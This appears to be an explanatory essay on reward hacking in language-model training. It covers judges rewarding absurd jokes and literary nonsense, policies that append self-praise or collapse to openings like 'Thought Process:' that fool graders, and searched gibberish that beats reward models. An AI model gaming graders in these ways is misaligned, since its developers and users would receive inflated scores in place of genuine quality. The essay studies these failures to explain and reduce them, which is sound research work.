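Absurdity is an easy way to be original. A good joke's ending makes sense of what came before in an unexpected way, which is hard to write. A random ending is just as unexpected, and a judge that doesn't check whether it makes sense may score it just as highly. The bonus joke works like the extra paragraph in a rubric-graded medical answer.

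Suspecting that the rubric gave originality too much weight, agg wrote a second prompt that asked GPT-4.1 only how funny the joke was and told it to consider originality in its answer. The score rose again, though no joke got more than 9 out of 10. One of the two jokes that tied for first involved a timeshare in hell. GPT-4.1 seemed to give oddly high scores to jokes about the devil swindling people, so agg went back to an earlier saved copy of the policy and trained it again for a few hours.

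The new winner was about a cat and a laser pointer. According to a description one commenter got from Claude 3.7, the cat speaks and gets fired, and the joke then moves on to wizardry, portals to a "Realm of Snacks" and mice forming a union. It ends with someone accidentally sending a LinkedIn message.

The jokes therefore had a new subject after the restart but the same flaw. Another commenter wondered whether Qwen simply tended to write about hell and cats. If so, the topics came from Qwen, and GPT-4.1's scores selected for the disjointed plots. In reasoning that GPT-4.1 never saw, Qwen also aimed to make the winning joke absurd and "oddly profound", although agg had asked for neither. The evidence is still thin, since it consists of a handful of printed jokes and the opinions of agg and a few commenters. Nobody asked a larger group of people to rate the jokes without knowing where they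 came from.

### Other judges and other prompts

The commenters' tests suggest that the wording of the question strongly affects how Claude rates a joke. One commenter asked Claude 3.7 how funny the cat joke was. Claude gave it 6 out of 10 but couldn't explain what was funny about it. The commenter asked again, adding that there would be many jokes, some good and some bad, and that Claude should be completely honest. This time Claude gave it 3 and correctly criticized it as a collection of unconnected ideas. When someone else tried to repeat this, Claude again called the joke disjointed but gave it 7. Including a few example jokes in the prompt seemed to help.

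In the second person's test, Claude described the flaw and still gave a high mark, so failing to notice nonsense is only part of the problem. *Puns Lost in Translation* (2026) cites earlier research in which model judges tended to go along with a premise in the question, particularly when interpreting humor. Asking how funny a joke is implies that it is at least somewhat funny. A developer could reduce this effect by asking the judge to rank two or more jokes, as one commenter suggested, though a judge with poor taste would still rank them badly.

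Another commenter tried to write a better grading prompt and was surprised by how hard it was. OpenAI's o4-mini, told to save all the humor for the last sentence, wrote a joke whose narrator builds a basement laboratory, sequences gluten and studies the pedigrees of old grains. The narrator realizes the whole search was for "my family history in my sourdough starter". The joke has a setup and a reversal, and "pedigree" may be the start of a pun, but the commenter couldn't work out what it meant. GPT-4o and Claude both rated it funnier than the most popular joke ever posted on a Reddit forum for clean jokes. Gemini rated it only slightly lower.

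The commenter hadn't trained any model to produce the sourdough joke. A single request was enough, which suggests that language models already overrate text with the outward shape of a joke, before any training against a particular judge. If that is right, agg's training mostly amplified an existing error. A long search for a rare weakness in GPT-4.1 would have been unnecessary. (When a commenter rewarded o4-mini's ratings of unfunniness instead, the result was a nonsense string, but agg's policy stayed in plain English.)

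Another commenter proposed averaging the scores of three different judges, which might make the reward harder to exploit, but only if the judges make different mistakes. In February 2026, a forum user published six short stories, describing them as close to the best that AI could then write. A panel of leading models had put each story through hundreds of edits, ratings and comparisons, and models outside the panel also rated the results highly. One human reader thought the stories were full of chatbot mannerisms, "in a bad way".

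The stories also had to include ten set elements, and their publisher conceded that this almost never leads to fiction people enjoy. The requirement may explain some of the reader's dislike, but not why the outside models rated the stories highly. If all the models have similar taste, their agreement is only weak evidence that the stories are good.

### Perfect marks for machine-written stories

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) reports a larger comparison of ordinary short stories. It used 100 human stories from a collection of responses to writing prompts and another 100 written by five language models. People and a model judge rated the stories on creativity and ten related qualities without being told who had written them.

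| Average rating out of 5 | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Model judge, human stories | Model judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
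| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |

The judge gave every AI story full marks on six of the eleven qualities (the first five in the table and effectiveness). People rated the AI stories significantly higher on elaboration and authenticity, and found no significant difference between the two sets on the other nine qualities.

So the AI stories weren't bad by human standards. n-tv's *Kurzgeschichten von ChatGPT finden viele Menschen fesselnder* (2026) likewise reports a study in which many people found ChatGPT's short stories more gripping than human ones. The judge mistakenly treated a slight or nonexistent advantage as perfection.

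The judge's ratings of the human stories also agreed poorly with people's ratings. The rank correlation between them, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders, was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. People's ratings of creativity correlated most with novelty, originality, surprise and a few similar qualities. The judge's creativity ratings correlated most with elaboration and not at all with surprise. A policy trained to seem creative to this judge could therefore score well by adding detail, which would bring back the familiar problem of long answers.

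If such a judge gave 5.00 to all 16 stories in a group, none would be above average and the policy would learn nothing from them. A developer would need a finer scale or direct comparisons between stories. The study shows that the judge preferred AI-written fiction in general, but it doesn't show a preference for nonsense or which AI stories would score highest under those methods.

### Nonsense that GPT-5 rated highly

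Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, directly tested how OpenAI's models rate literary nonsense. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a story by the news agency AFP published in The Star, describes the 2026 version of the test. Heilig started with three short, plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10. He repeated the test many times with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time.

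One of the most extreme versions reads "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void", and later mentions a fluorescent hum and "Photons whispering prayers". It draws on easily recognized categories, with "corpus" and "haemorrhaged" for the body, "cryptographic hash" for jargon, and the humming light for noir. "Photons whispering prayers" is grammatical, but nothing around it suggests what photons might pray about or what their whispering would look like.

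Heilig found that the models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on. Adding nonsense to an argument also changed how the models evaluated the argument, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. The Star doesn't give the scores or the number of trials, so it is unclear whether scores rose steadily as the text got stranger or jumped at some point. The difference would matter for training because a steady rise would lead a policy gradually from plain prose to gibberish, while a policy might never find an isolated peak.

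After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT describing some of his exact test phrases as a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognize them. The model's training data could also have included accounts of the experiment. Either way, a fixed set of published phrases becomes less useful as a test over time.

### Was GPT-5 trained on such ratings?

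Heilig's interest in the subject began with GPT-5's fiction. In 2025 he argued that its stories sounded literary but often contained images that made no sense, and that OpenAI had optimized the model for text that other language models would rate highly. One person who had GPT-5 write several stories said it regularly produced "eerily perfect" sentences, but more often its similes were off in a way that was hard to pin down.

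Heilig's test shows what OpenAI's models rate highly. He infers that GPT-5 learned to write this way from such ratings, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. The goblin episode makes his inference more plausible, because OpenAI did reward a style in that case.

But a model's writing and its ratings could match without any such training. The same network produces both, so a mistaken standard for good prose would affect both. Readers discussing Heilig's 2025 findings also mentioned that Claude, made by another company, judged GPT-5's prose to be literature. If Claude makes the same mistake, OpenAI's reward is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Both models may have learned from human writing that dense imagery and rare words usually belong to serious literature, without learning to tell when they fail.

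*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared 40 stories by GPT-5 with 40 by the older GPT-4o. It measured their perplexity, which is how hard it was for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to predict each next token. Perplexity was 9.5 for GPT-4o and 16.3 for GPT-5, so predicting each token was roughly as hard as choosing among 9 or 10 equally likely tokens for GPT-4o and 16 for GPT-5. GPT-5's sentences were also about six and a half words shorter on average.

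Both strange images and good ones would make a story harder to predict. The increase also appears outside OpenAI. Stories by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had a perplexity of 8.9, compared with 5.1 for DeepSeek-V3. Across both companies, the reasoning model's story was less predictable in all 60 pairs. The way developers train reasoning models may therefore make their prose less predictable, whether or not anyone rewards literary style.

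Tutone and colleagues' results even point slightly against Heilig's inference. Their judge tended to give lower scores to stories that were less predictable to it, so training against it should have made GPT-5's stories more predictable, not less. However, they ran a different test. The human stories were less predictable than the AI ones, and the judge's general preference for AI stories could have produced much of the correlation. Also, none of their stories resembled Heilig's word salad, which GPT rated highly even though it is less predictable than almost any other text.

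The habit may not be confined to fiction. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that leading models overuse rare word sequences, inanimate subjects and verbs made from nouns, compared with paraphrases. "Photons whispering prayers" has an inanimate subject and is a rare sequence. The researchers looked mainly at conversations, and the effects were smaller in essays. If a reward for literary style were the main cause, the habit should be strongest in stories and much weaker in answers to requests for spreadsheet help.

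Only OpenAI can compare stories from successive saved copies of GPT-5, which would largely settle the matter. If the odd images became more common only during reinforcement learning, and a particular judge's scores rose with them, Heilig would probably be right.

### Would people do any better?

Henry Shevlin, who took no part in Heilig's work and is associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, told AFP that the effect is a way an AI's judgment can be "short circuited", but he doubted that people are very different. He thinks almost all forms of intelligence have blind spots and biases.

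Two well-known hoaxes support him. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal got an article full of deliberate nonsense about quantum gravity into *Social Text*, an academic journal of cultural studies. In 1944 the Australian magazine *Angry Penguins* celebrated the poems of Ern Malley, a dead mechanic whom two poets had invented. They had assembled his work partly from phrases in whatever books were at hand, to mock modern poetry. Some critics continued to admire the poems after the hoax was exposed.

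In both hoaxes, though, the author's background made the work more convincing. Sokal was a real physicist writing about physics, and *Social Text* didn't send articles to outside reviewers at the time. Ern Malley had a sad life story. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) found that both people and models judge literary style partly by who supposedly wrote it. Heilig's phrases, as The Star describes them, had no such author attached, and GPT rated them highly on their wording.

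Obscure writing also wins prizes without any hoax. John Ashbery won a Pulitzer Prize in 1976 for poetry that even admirers find very hard to paraphrase. They aren't necessarily being fooled, since readers can enjoy a poem's tone, rhythm or train of thought without being able to say what it means. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, found no significant difference between readers' average ratings for making sense of modern poems (1.61) and deliberate nonsense poems (1.71), all written by people. Readers did rate the nonsense poems as less serious. They also rated AI-written nonsense poems as making more sense than either group.

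The Czech readers knew that the modern poems made little sense to them, but their ratings of sense don't show whether they thought the poems were good. For Shevlin's comparison, people would need to rate Heilig's altered texts and the plain original without knowing where they came from. Some would surely prefer the version with photons. If most did, Heilig's result would be less about AI than about the phrase "literary quality", which may lead anyone to look for fancy words and pass over a plain description of a man walking in the rain.

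The comparison with people is much weaker for jokes. A reader who doesn't understand a poem may assume that the fault is their own, but a listener who doesn't understand a joke generally doesn't laugh, so the comedian finds out within seconds. GPT-4.1 only gives a score, and that score can be high because the text resembles something people find funny.

Even if people and models were equally easy to fool, fooling a model during training would have different consequences, because a policy can exploit the same judge thousands of times, while Sokal fooled one journal once. Shevlin warned that processes with little human oversight are "ripe for exploitation", and gave the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

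The hoaxes also make it hard to call pretentious nonsense new. Sokal and the inventors of Ern Malley wrote it specifically to get past someone's judgment, so even its use has a precedent. The cat joke resembles the jokes of small children who have learned how a joke sounds but not how it works. They string together silly events and wait for the laugh, and if adults laugh to be kind, they usually tell another.

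## Self-praise, empty openings and nonsense strings that graders reward

Sokal and the inventors of Ern Malley let editors decide for themselves that the nonsense was good. A writer can also tell the grader that the work deserves a high mark, and some language models learn to do this in training. Others learn to write only the opening line of an answer, and a few produce strings that don't belong to any language.

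Researchers also find such text deliberately, by searching for whatever a reward model scores highest. The results show where the reward model is weak, but they count as overoptimization artifacts only if a policy also learns to produce them in ordinary training, which is meant to improve its answers. Most of the strangest strings come from searches, so they are weaker evidence about trained models than they seem.

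### Answers that explain their own merits

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, report that models trained for creative writing often append a long explanation of how perfectly the piece meets the request, even when it doesn't. The Alibaba team, which works mostly in Chinese, prints three answers from a model trained first to imitate sample answers and then against a conventional reward model.

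One user wanted words for a farewell card to a cat of 15 years. The model wrote four versions, then added design notes, including an explanation that mentioning the 15 years strengthens the feeling. Another user wanted a photo caption that paid subtle tribute to the film *Roman Holiday*. The model wrote several captions and analyzed each one. It praised the words "Roman Holiday" in one caption for suggesting the film by its setting without quoting the title, although those words are the title. A third user wanted a text message to comfort a friend after a breakup. The model put a heading above the message that called it emotionally intelligent and ended with a claim that it balanced empathy with a sense of boundaries, both of which the user would have to delete before sending it.

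Jia and colleagues measured the habit in three related models. The first two started from Qwen3-32B-Base, a pretrained model that had not been fine-tuned on sample answers.

| Model | Average answer length | Average length of the explanation | Explanation as a share of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against a conventional reward model | 1,872 | 417 | 22% |
| Trained with the team's own method | 1,292 | 58 | 4% |
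| Trained only to imitate sample answers | 1,251 | 125 | 10% |

The paper gives no unit for these lengths, which could be characters or tokens, but the shares are the same either way. It also gives no figures for Qwen3-32B-Base itself, so we can't tell from the table how much of the behavior reinforcement learning added. The last row suggests that a model can learn a milder version by imitation alone.

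Length bias probably contributes, because the rest of the first model's text was also longer, at about 1,450 compared with about 1,230 for the second. But an explanation has an advantage over ordinary padding, because in it the model repeats the user's requirements and states that the answer meets them. A reward model that checks loosely for signs of those requirements could find them in the explanation instead of the piece.

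The team's method replaces the conventional reward model with a language model that compares two answers, writes out criteria and a critique, and then scores both. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it beats another answer picked at random from the same group, and −1 if it doesn't. Surprisingly, this grader matched people's choices on only 57.5% of creative-writing comparisons, compared with 64.7% for the conventional reward model. A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is evidently a poor guide to the habits it will encourage, as Lamparth and colleagues also argued. But Jia and colleagues changed both the training algorithm and the grader, so either change could have shortened the explanations. The method also didn't always remove them. A model trained with it wrote a single farewell card for the cat, then added five design notes.

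People regularly praise their own work to graders. Job applicants do it in cover letters, and creative-writing students often hand in a commentary explaining to the examiner what their story achieves. The examiner has usually asked for this commentary, whereas the person with the dying cat wanted only a card.

### Openings with nothing after them

A policy can also earn a reward without writing an answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which this happened by accident. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small pretrained network, and it was trained on 30,000 questions with known answers. A 72-billion-parameter model from the same family received the question, the known answer and the policy's response, and judged whether the response was correct.

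During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply. The researchers then tested the finished policy on 5,000 new questions. Its entire response was "Thought Process:" in 94% of cases and "Let's solve this problem step by step." in another 3%. The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct, which is probably a higher score than such a small model could have achieved by trying to answer.

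These responses emerged during ordinary training, without anyone asking or looking for them. They are also very close to normal text. Worked solutions often start with such a line, so the policy only had to learn to stop after it. A second run shown in the paper didn't collapse, so a judge with this weakness doesn't always lead to collapse.

To measure how widespread the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten empty responses to questions from five collections, mostly in mathematics and general reasoning. Some of the responses were openings like those from the collapsed run. Others, including a colon, a full stop and a single blank space, came from the researchers' own search. The false-positive rate is the share of questions for which the judge marked an empty response correct.

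| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one collection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The highest rate for Claude Sonnet 4 came from a blank space submitted as the answer to high-school mathematics problems. The instructions told these judges to reject any unclear or incomplete solution. Newer models have replaced all of them, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

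Oddly, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did much worse than the 7-billion-parameter one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large judge tends to solve the problem itself, find that its own solution matches the known answer, and mark the response correct without properly checking it. To test this, they removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the known answer to compare. On grade-school mathematics, the large model's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero. On a collection of general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation can't account for all the false positives.

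The large Qwen judge may solve the easier mathematics problems itself, in which case the wording of the response would hardly matter. The results fit this explanation well. On grade-school problems, the judge accepted a blank space 89.0% of the time and "Thought process:" 90.9% of the time. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, it accepted the blank space only 17.9% of the time but "Thought process:" 82.3% of the time. Perhaps the judge couldn't solve many of the AIME problems and relied more on whether the response looked like the start of a solution.

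Asking the judge to reason before deciding, and taking a majority vote of five attempts, gave mixed results. The large model's average rate dropped from 51.4% to 5.3% on a multi-subject collection, but rose to 95.5% on grade-school mathematics.

Additional training worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions written by another model, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled these fragments incorrect. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples of right and wrong responses. Its average false-positive rate was 0.1%, and its verdicts on real answers still closely matched people's. But most of that improvement didn't require the fragments. An earlier judge, trained from the same Qwen model on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone, already averaged 1.1%. The labels in those examples came from the same 72-billion-parameter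 Qwen model that had rewarded the collapsed policy. Its verdicts on real attempts were evidently good enough to train a smaller model to reject empty ones.

Students also hand in answers that stop after the opening, usually because they have run out of time. A student who writes "Let x be the number of apples" and then gives up may be hoping for a mark for method, but no sensible student would expect full marks for it or do it on nearly every question of the exam.

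### Nonsense from ordinary training

Jia and colleagues noticed that some responses from the Alibaba model with the longest explanations became largely unreadable during training, a rare case of gibberish from ordinary training against a reward model. The model still scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public writing benchmark, the highest of the nine systems they compared. On their own scorer, which they had checked against people's ratings, it scored 2.83, compared with 3.84 for the model trained with their method. They cross out the 8.87 in the paper as probably inflated.

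This is the closest parallel so far to Karpathy's story of the math solutions that turned into "dhdhdhdh", and unlike that story, it has a written report. But Jia and colleagues print none of the gibberish and don't report how the reward model scored it. Training could have become unstable and produced nonsense that the reward model scored low. The WritingBench result shows that a different scorer rated the model far too highly, which makes it more plausible that the gibberish was rewarded but doesn't establish it.

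The starting model also seems to have mattered. When the team used a conventional reward model to train a network that had already learned to imitate sample answers, the network produced the readable, overexplained texts about the cat and *Roman Holiday*. People compared its answers with those of a model trained by the team's own method from the same starting point, and called 120 of 166 pairs a tie.

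In the other example, a commenter on the joke experiment reversed the task and rewarded a model for writing the least funny joke possible. Qwen's top entry was about a dog who is a terrible listener, and it included a note that told the grader "literally no one would laugh at it". The commenter found it funnier than the jokes that had won the original experiment.

The commenter also tried phi-4-reasoning, a small model from Microsoft, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge. The resulting joke is about why the coffee bean failed at prom. Its answer starts with a few broken syllables, repeats the non-word "bʉʅ" dozens of times with occasional changes to its first letter, and ends with rows of capital A's. The model then explained the joke as a classic "knock, knock" response with the stale punchline "To get to the other side", neither of which appears in the joke. O4-mini gave the joke 10 out of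 10 for unfunniness.

That score isn't obviously a mistake, because the commenter had asked for something unfunny and a long string of non-words is unfunny. The judge more clearly erred by accepting the string as a joke and overlooking a plainly false explanation. It is also unclear which part earned the 10. The explanation convincingly describes a tired, predictable joke, so o4-mini may have graded the description and given little weight to the string. If so, the exploit is self-praise again and the string is incidental, since small language models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves without any reward for it. Scoring the two parts separately would have settled this. The commenter posted only one output and no record of how the score changed during training.

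Most overtrained policies don't end up like this. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes policies trained for three times as many steps as gave the best results. In a simulated setting with a gold reward model, the overtrained policy often still wrote good answers with only minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The researchers also tested answers from overtrained policies on three leading reward models, using pairs where people could say which answer was better. In about a fifth of the pairs, the reward model scored the worse answer higher. This fits the view that ordinary training mostly exaggerates familiar habits, although three times the best number of steps is a modest excess compared with OpenAI's overoptimized policy of 2020.

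### Nonsense that researchers searched for

Bukharin and colleagues, mainly at Nvidia, used these overtrained policies as a baseline for a deliberate search. They trained another policy to find answers that one reward model scored highly and a second scored very low, reasoning that such disagreement usually means the first model is wrong. People agreed that the answers were bad in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model.

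Each of the three reward models had a different weakness. A 27-billion-parameter model from Skywork gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and its 340-billion-parameter model rewarded text without punctuation. The policy started as an ordinary Llama assistant, and the researchers trained it with a standard reinforcement-learning method. It produced these answers because they rewarded it for finding mistakes.

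The search still has some bearing on ordinary training. Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of the bad answers with normal answers marked as better, added the pairs to the data for a smaller reward model, and retrained it. After two rounds, the search stopped finding weaknesses. Policies could then train against the new reward model for two to three times as many steps before their answers got worse. Teaching the reward model to mark down the bad answers should have made little difference if ordinary training would never produce anything like them. The extra data may also have taught the reward model something more general about bad answers, since policies trained against it were more stable but their peak performance was only slightly better.

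A search like this can miss things, but for very short answers researchers can check every possibility. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reward models by having each one score every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary contained about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including scraps of computer code, emoji and pieces of words in many languages.

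In the two reward models that Christian and colleagues discuss in most detail, the top-scoring answers were almost all sensible, which is evidence against a general tendency for reward models to score nonsense highly. The smaller model ranked "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder" near the top, along with "sonder", a word invented in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as complex as one's own. The larger model ranked "freedom" first. The strangest of its top answers was ".life", in sixth place, and code fragments such as ".assertFalse" were among its lowest-scoring answers.

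The high-scoring text became less orderly as answers got longer. The researchers could not score every possible sentence, so they used a method that starts with a string and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. For the best thing ever, one search of the smaller model ended with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" For the worst thing ever, another result begins with an announcement that a PhD is present and ends with "This famous response WINS!" That search started from a row of x's, so the self-praise did not come from imitating a chatbot. Strings of programming terms still scored very low. The high-scoring strings are ungrammatical but recognizably cheerful and boastful, much as OpenAI's overoptimized summaries were recognizably complaints. No policy learned to write them, and Christian and colleagues expect that the grammar would distinguish such text from a finished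 language model's output.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched much further from human writing, allowing text that isn't language and using no KL penalty. They tested two newer reward models from Skywork, one of which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. For comparison, they also scored random tokens and GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts.

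| Text | Average score, Llama-based reward model | Average score, Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Gibberish from one version of the search | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Gibberish from another version | 43.8 | 14.8 |

The gibberish beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt at least 92% of the time in all four tests. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The winning text repeats programming terms, such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with fragments of several languages. The Llama-based reward model gave it 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap implies that people would choose GPT-5's story about twice in a million comparisons.

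Random tokens score low, so these reward models don't simply overrate anything unfamiliar. Only optimization found the rare strings that score extremely well, as Karpathy's account of adversarial examples would predict. It found these strings in trained reward models that do well on ordinary tests.

Zhang and colleagues also truncated some of the gibberish strings and rescored them. Removing the last eighth of each string lowered the average score on the Llama-based model from above 30 to about 7, well below GPT-5's average. So the reward model wasn't adding a few points for each repetition of some fragment. A stricter limit on answer length would have blocked these strings, though a new search under that limit might well have found others.

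The search shows that high-scoring nonsense strings exist, but not that a company training an assistant against the same reward models would get "BrowserAnimationModule". The assistant's policy would begin with readable answers, a KL penalty would normally keep it near them, and somebody would probably look at the output.

Even unreadable text written for an automatic scorer has a loose human precedent. In the 1990s, website owners hid long lists of repeated keywords on their pages to rank higher in search engines. But they chose words that customers might search for, and could have explained each choice. It is hard to imagine anyone guessing that a reward model would give a story about a dog a higher score for including "BrowserAnimationModule".

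## How training reaches text that sampling would almost never produce

Zhang and colleagues found strings like "BrowserAnimationModule" by searching for them, and no policy learned to write them. Ordinary training could produce such text only if its reward outweighed the KL penalty and the policy sampled it during training. Odd text can meet the first condition quite easily, but the second is much harder, which probably explains why most artifacts are still readable.

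### What the objective favors

The earlier calculation about answer length used a formula for the ideal result of penalized training. The formula follows from the objective in a few steps. Write p(y) for the starting model's probability of an answer y and r(y) for its reward, and define

q(y) = p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the sum of p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(q(y)/p(y)) + β log Z. If we put this in place of the reward in the objective, the terms with p(y) cancel, leaving

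expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model) = β log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ q).

Training can't change β log Z. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible policy is q.

Suppose that strange answers of some kind have a total probability of e^−40 under the starting model, or about 1 in 235 quadrillion. That is about as unlikely as a particular string of five words, each with a 1 in 3,000 chance of coming next. Suppose also that ordinary answers all get the same score and the strange ones score 3 points higher. The formula then multiplies the odds of a strange answer by e^(3/β).

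| β | Odds of an odd answer against an ordinary one | Share of odd answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | e^−10 | 0.005% |
| 0.08 | e^−2.5 | 8% |
| 0.07 | e^2.9 | 95% |
| 0.05 | e^20 | Nearly 100% |

The change is abrupt because the reward is in an exponent. A policy that gave only odd answers would be about 40 nats from the starting model, so its penalty would be 40β. At a β of 0.1, the penalty is 4 points, more than the 3 points of reward the policy gains. At 0.05, it is 2 points, and the odd answers dominate. The switch happens at a β of 3/40, or 0.075.

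These values of β are hard to interpret without the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. But OpenAI used 0.05 for its final summarization policies, so it is not an extreme choice.

### Drawing more answers

Best-of-n can't make such a jump. Rank all possible answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, weighting each by its probability. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, while the best of n draws lands at position u with density n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the winners, which is log n + (n − 1) × the average of log u. Log u averages −1/n for the winners, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

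At n = 512, the divergence is 5.2 nats. The density never exceeds n, so choosing the best of 512 draws can make an odd answer at most 512 times as likely, raising its probability from e^−40 to no more than about e^−34. Getting one odd answer would take about e^40 draws, which is more than seven years of sampling for a single prompt at a billion draws a second.

### Why training needs small steps

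Reinforcement learning also depends on sampling, and the formula for q describes the best policy but not how to reach it. Baldo and colleagues trained their counseling policy on 102,400 of its own answers (200 steps, 32 prompts per step, 16 answers per prompt). If the policy had never changed, the chance that these included one of the odd answers would have been about 1 in 2 trillion.

But the policy does change, and each step starts from the result of the last. Suppose each of the five rare words adds 0.6 points by itself. At the original rate, the first would appear in about 34 of the 102,400 answers. Those answers would tend to score above average, so training would make the word more common. Once most answers contained it, the second word would appear after it in about one in 3,000 answers, and so on. Each word's 0.6 points also exceed its penalty, which at a β of 0.05 is 0.4 points (8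 nats).

Now suppose the complete string earns 3 points and any part of it earns nothing. The best policy is the same as before, but training has almost no chance of finding it.

The same limit appeared when Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems it almost never solved, rewarding only correct final answers. The reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had produced a correct solution to it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that such training makes no progress if the starting model can't generate any correct answers.

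A reward model gives every answer a score instead of marking it right or wrong, so a policy can earn slightly more reward for a change that goes only part of the way toward a high-scoring answer. This helps it find both better and worse answers. A misspelling like "thoghtwise" needs only one or two unusual tokens in an otherwise ordinary summary. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found seems much harder to reach. Without their last eighth, the strings scored well below GPT-5's answers on average, so training would have done little to reinforce the first seven-eighths in a policy that had learned them. Another route to those strings might exist, but nobody has shown one.

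### Where quality peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as a policy moves away from the starting model. Their "gold" reward model, which stood in for people, had 6 billion parameters. The reward models trained on its choices had between 3 million and 3 billion, and most policies had 1.2 billion. The gold model's choices contained no random mistakes, and most of the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty.

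Their formulas for the gold score were d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and each method has its own a and b. The first curve has slope a − 2b·d, so it peaks at d = a/2b with a gain of a²/4b. The second has slope a − b·log d − b, so it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) with a gain of b × e^(a/b − 1). Reinforcement learning loses its entire gain at about 2.7 times the peak distance, compared with twice for best-of-n. In terms of KL divergence, these are about 7.4 times and 4 times the value at the peak.

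Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher. More comparisons generally helped too, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the b term mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits the decrease in b as reward models grow.

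Adding a KL penalty made training settle sooner, much like stopping early, but didn't improve the gold score at any given KL distance. The researchers warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

Gao et al. warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n for the same improvement, yet it eventually reached a higher gold score. A large divergence also doesn't prove that the text is strange, because a policy that gave the same ordinary 48-token summary every time could easily be 100 nats from its starting model. Repetition is less likely to explain OpenAI's 250-nat policy, because the starting model can have given its typical token a probability of at most about 1 in 180.

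Developers can postpone the peak by collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k equal rounds raises the final gold score by b·d·log k, if a and b stay constant. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. Wang and colleagues likewise say that retraining helps less each time it is repeated.

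### What later work changed

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They find that with M comparisons and a limit of K nats on how far the policy moves, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. The policy should therefore move no further than about log M nats. With 300,000 comparisons, that is about 12.6 nats, and doubling the number of comparisons adds only 0.7. By this rule, moving 40 nats would require about e^40 comparisons.

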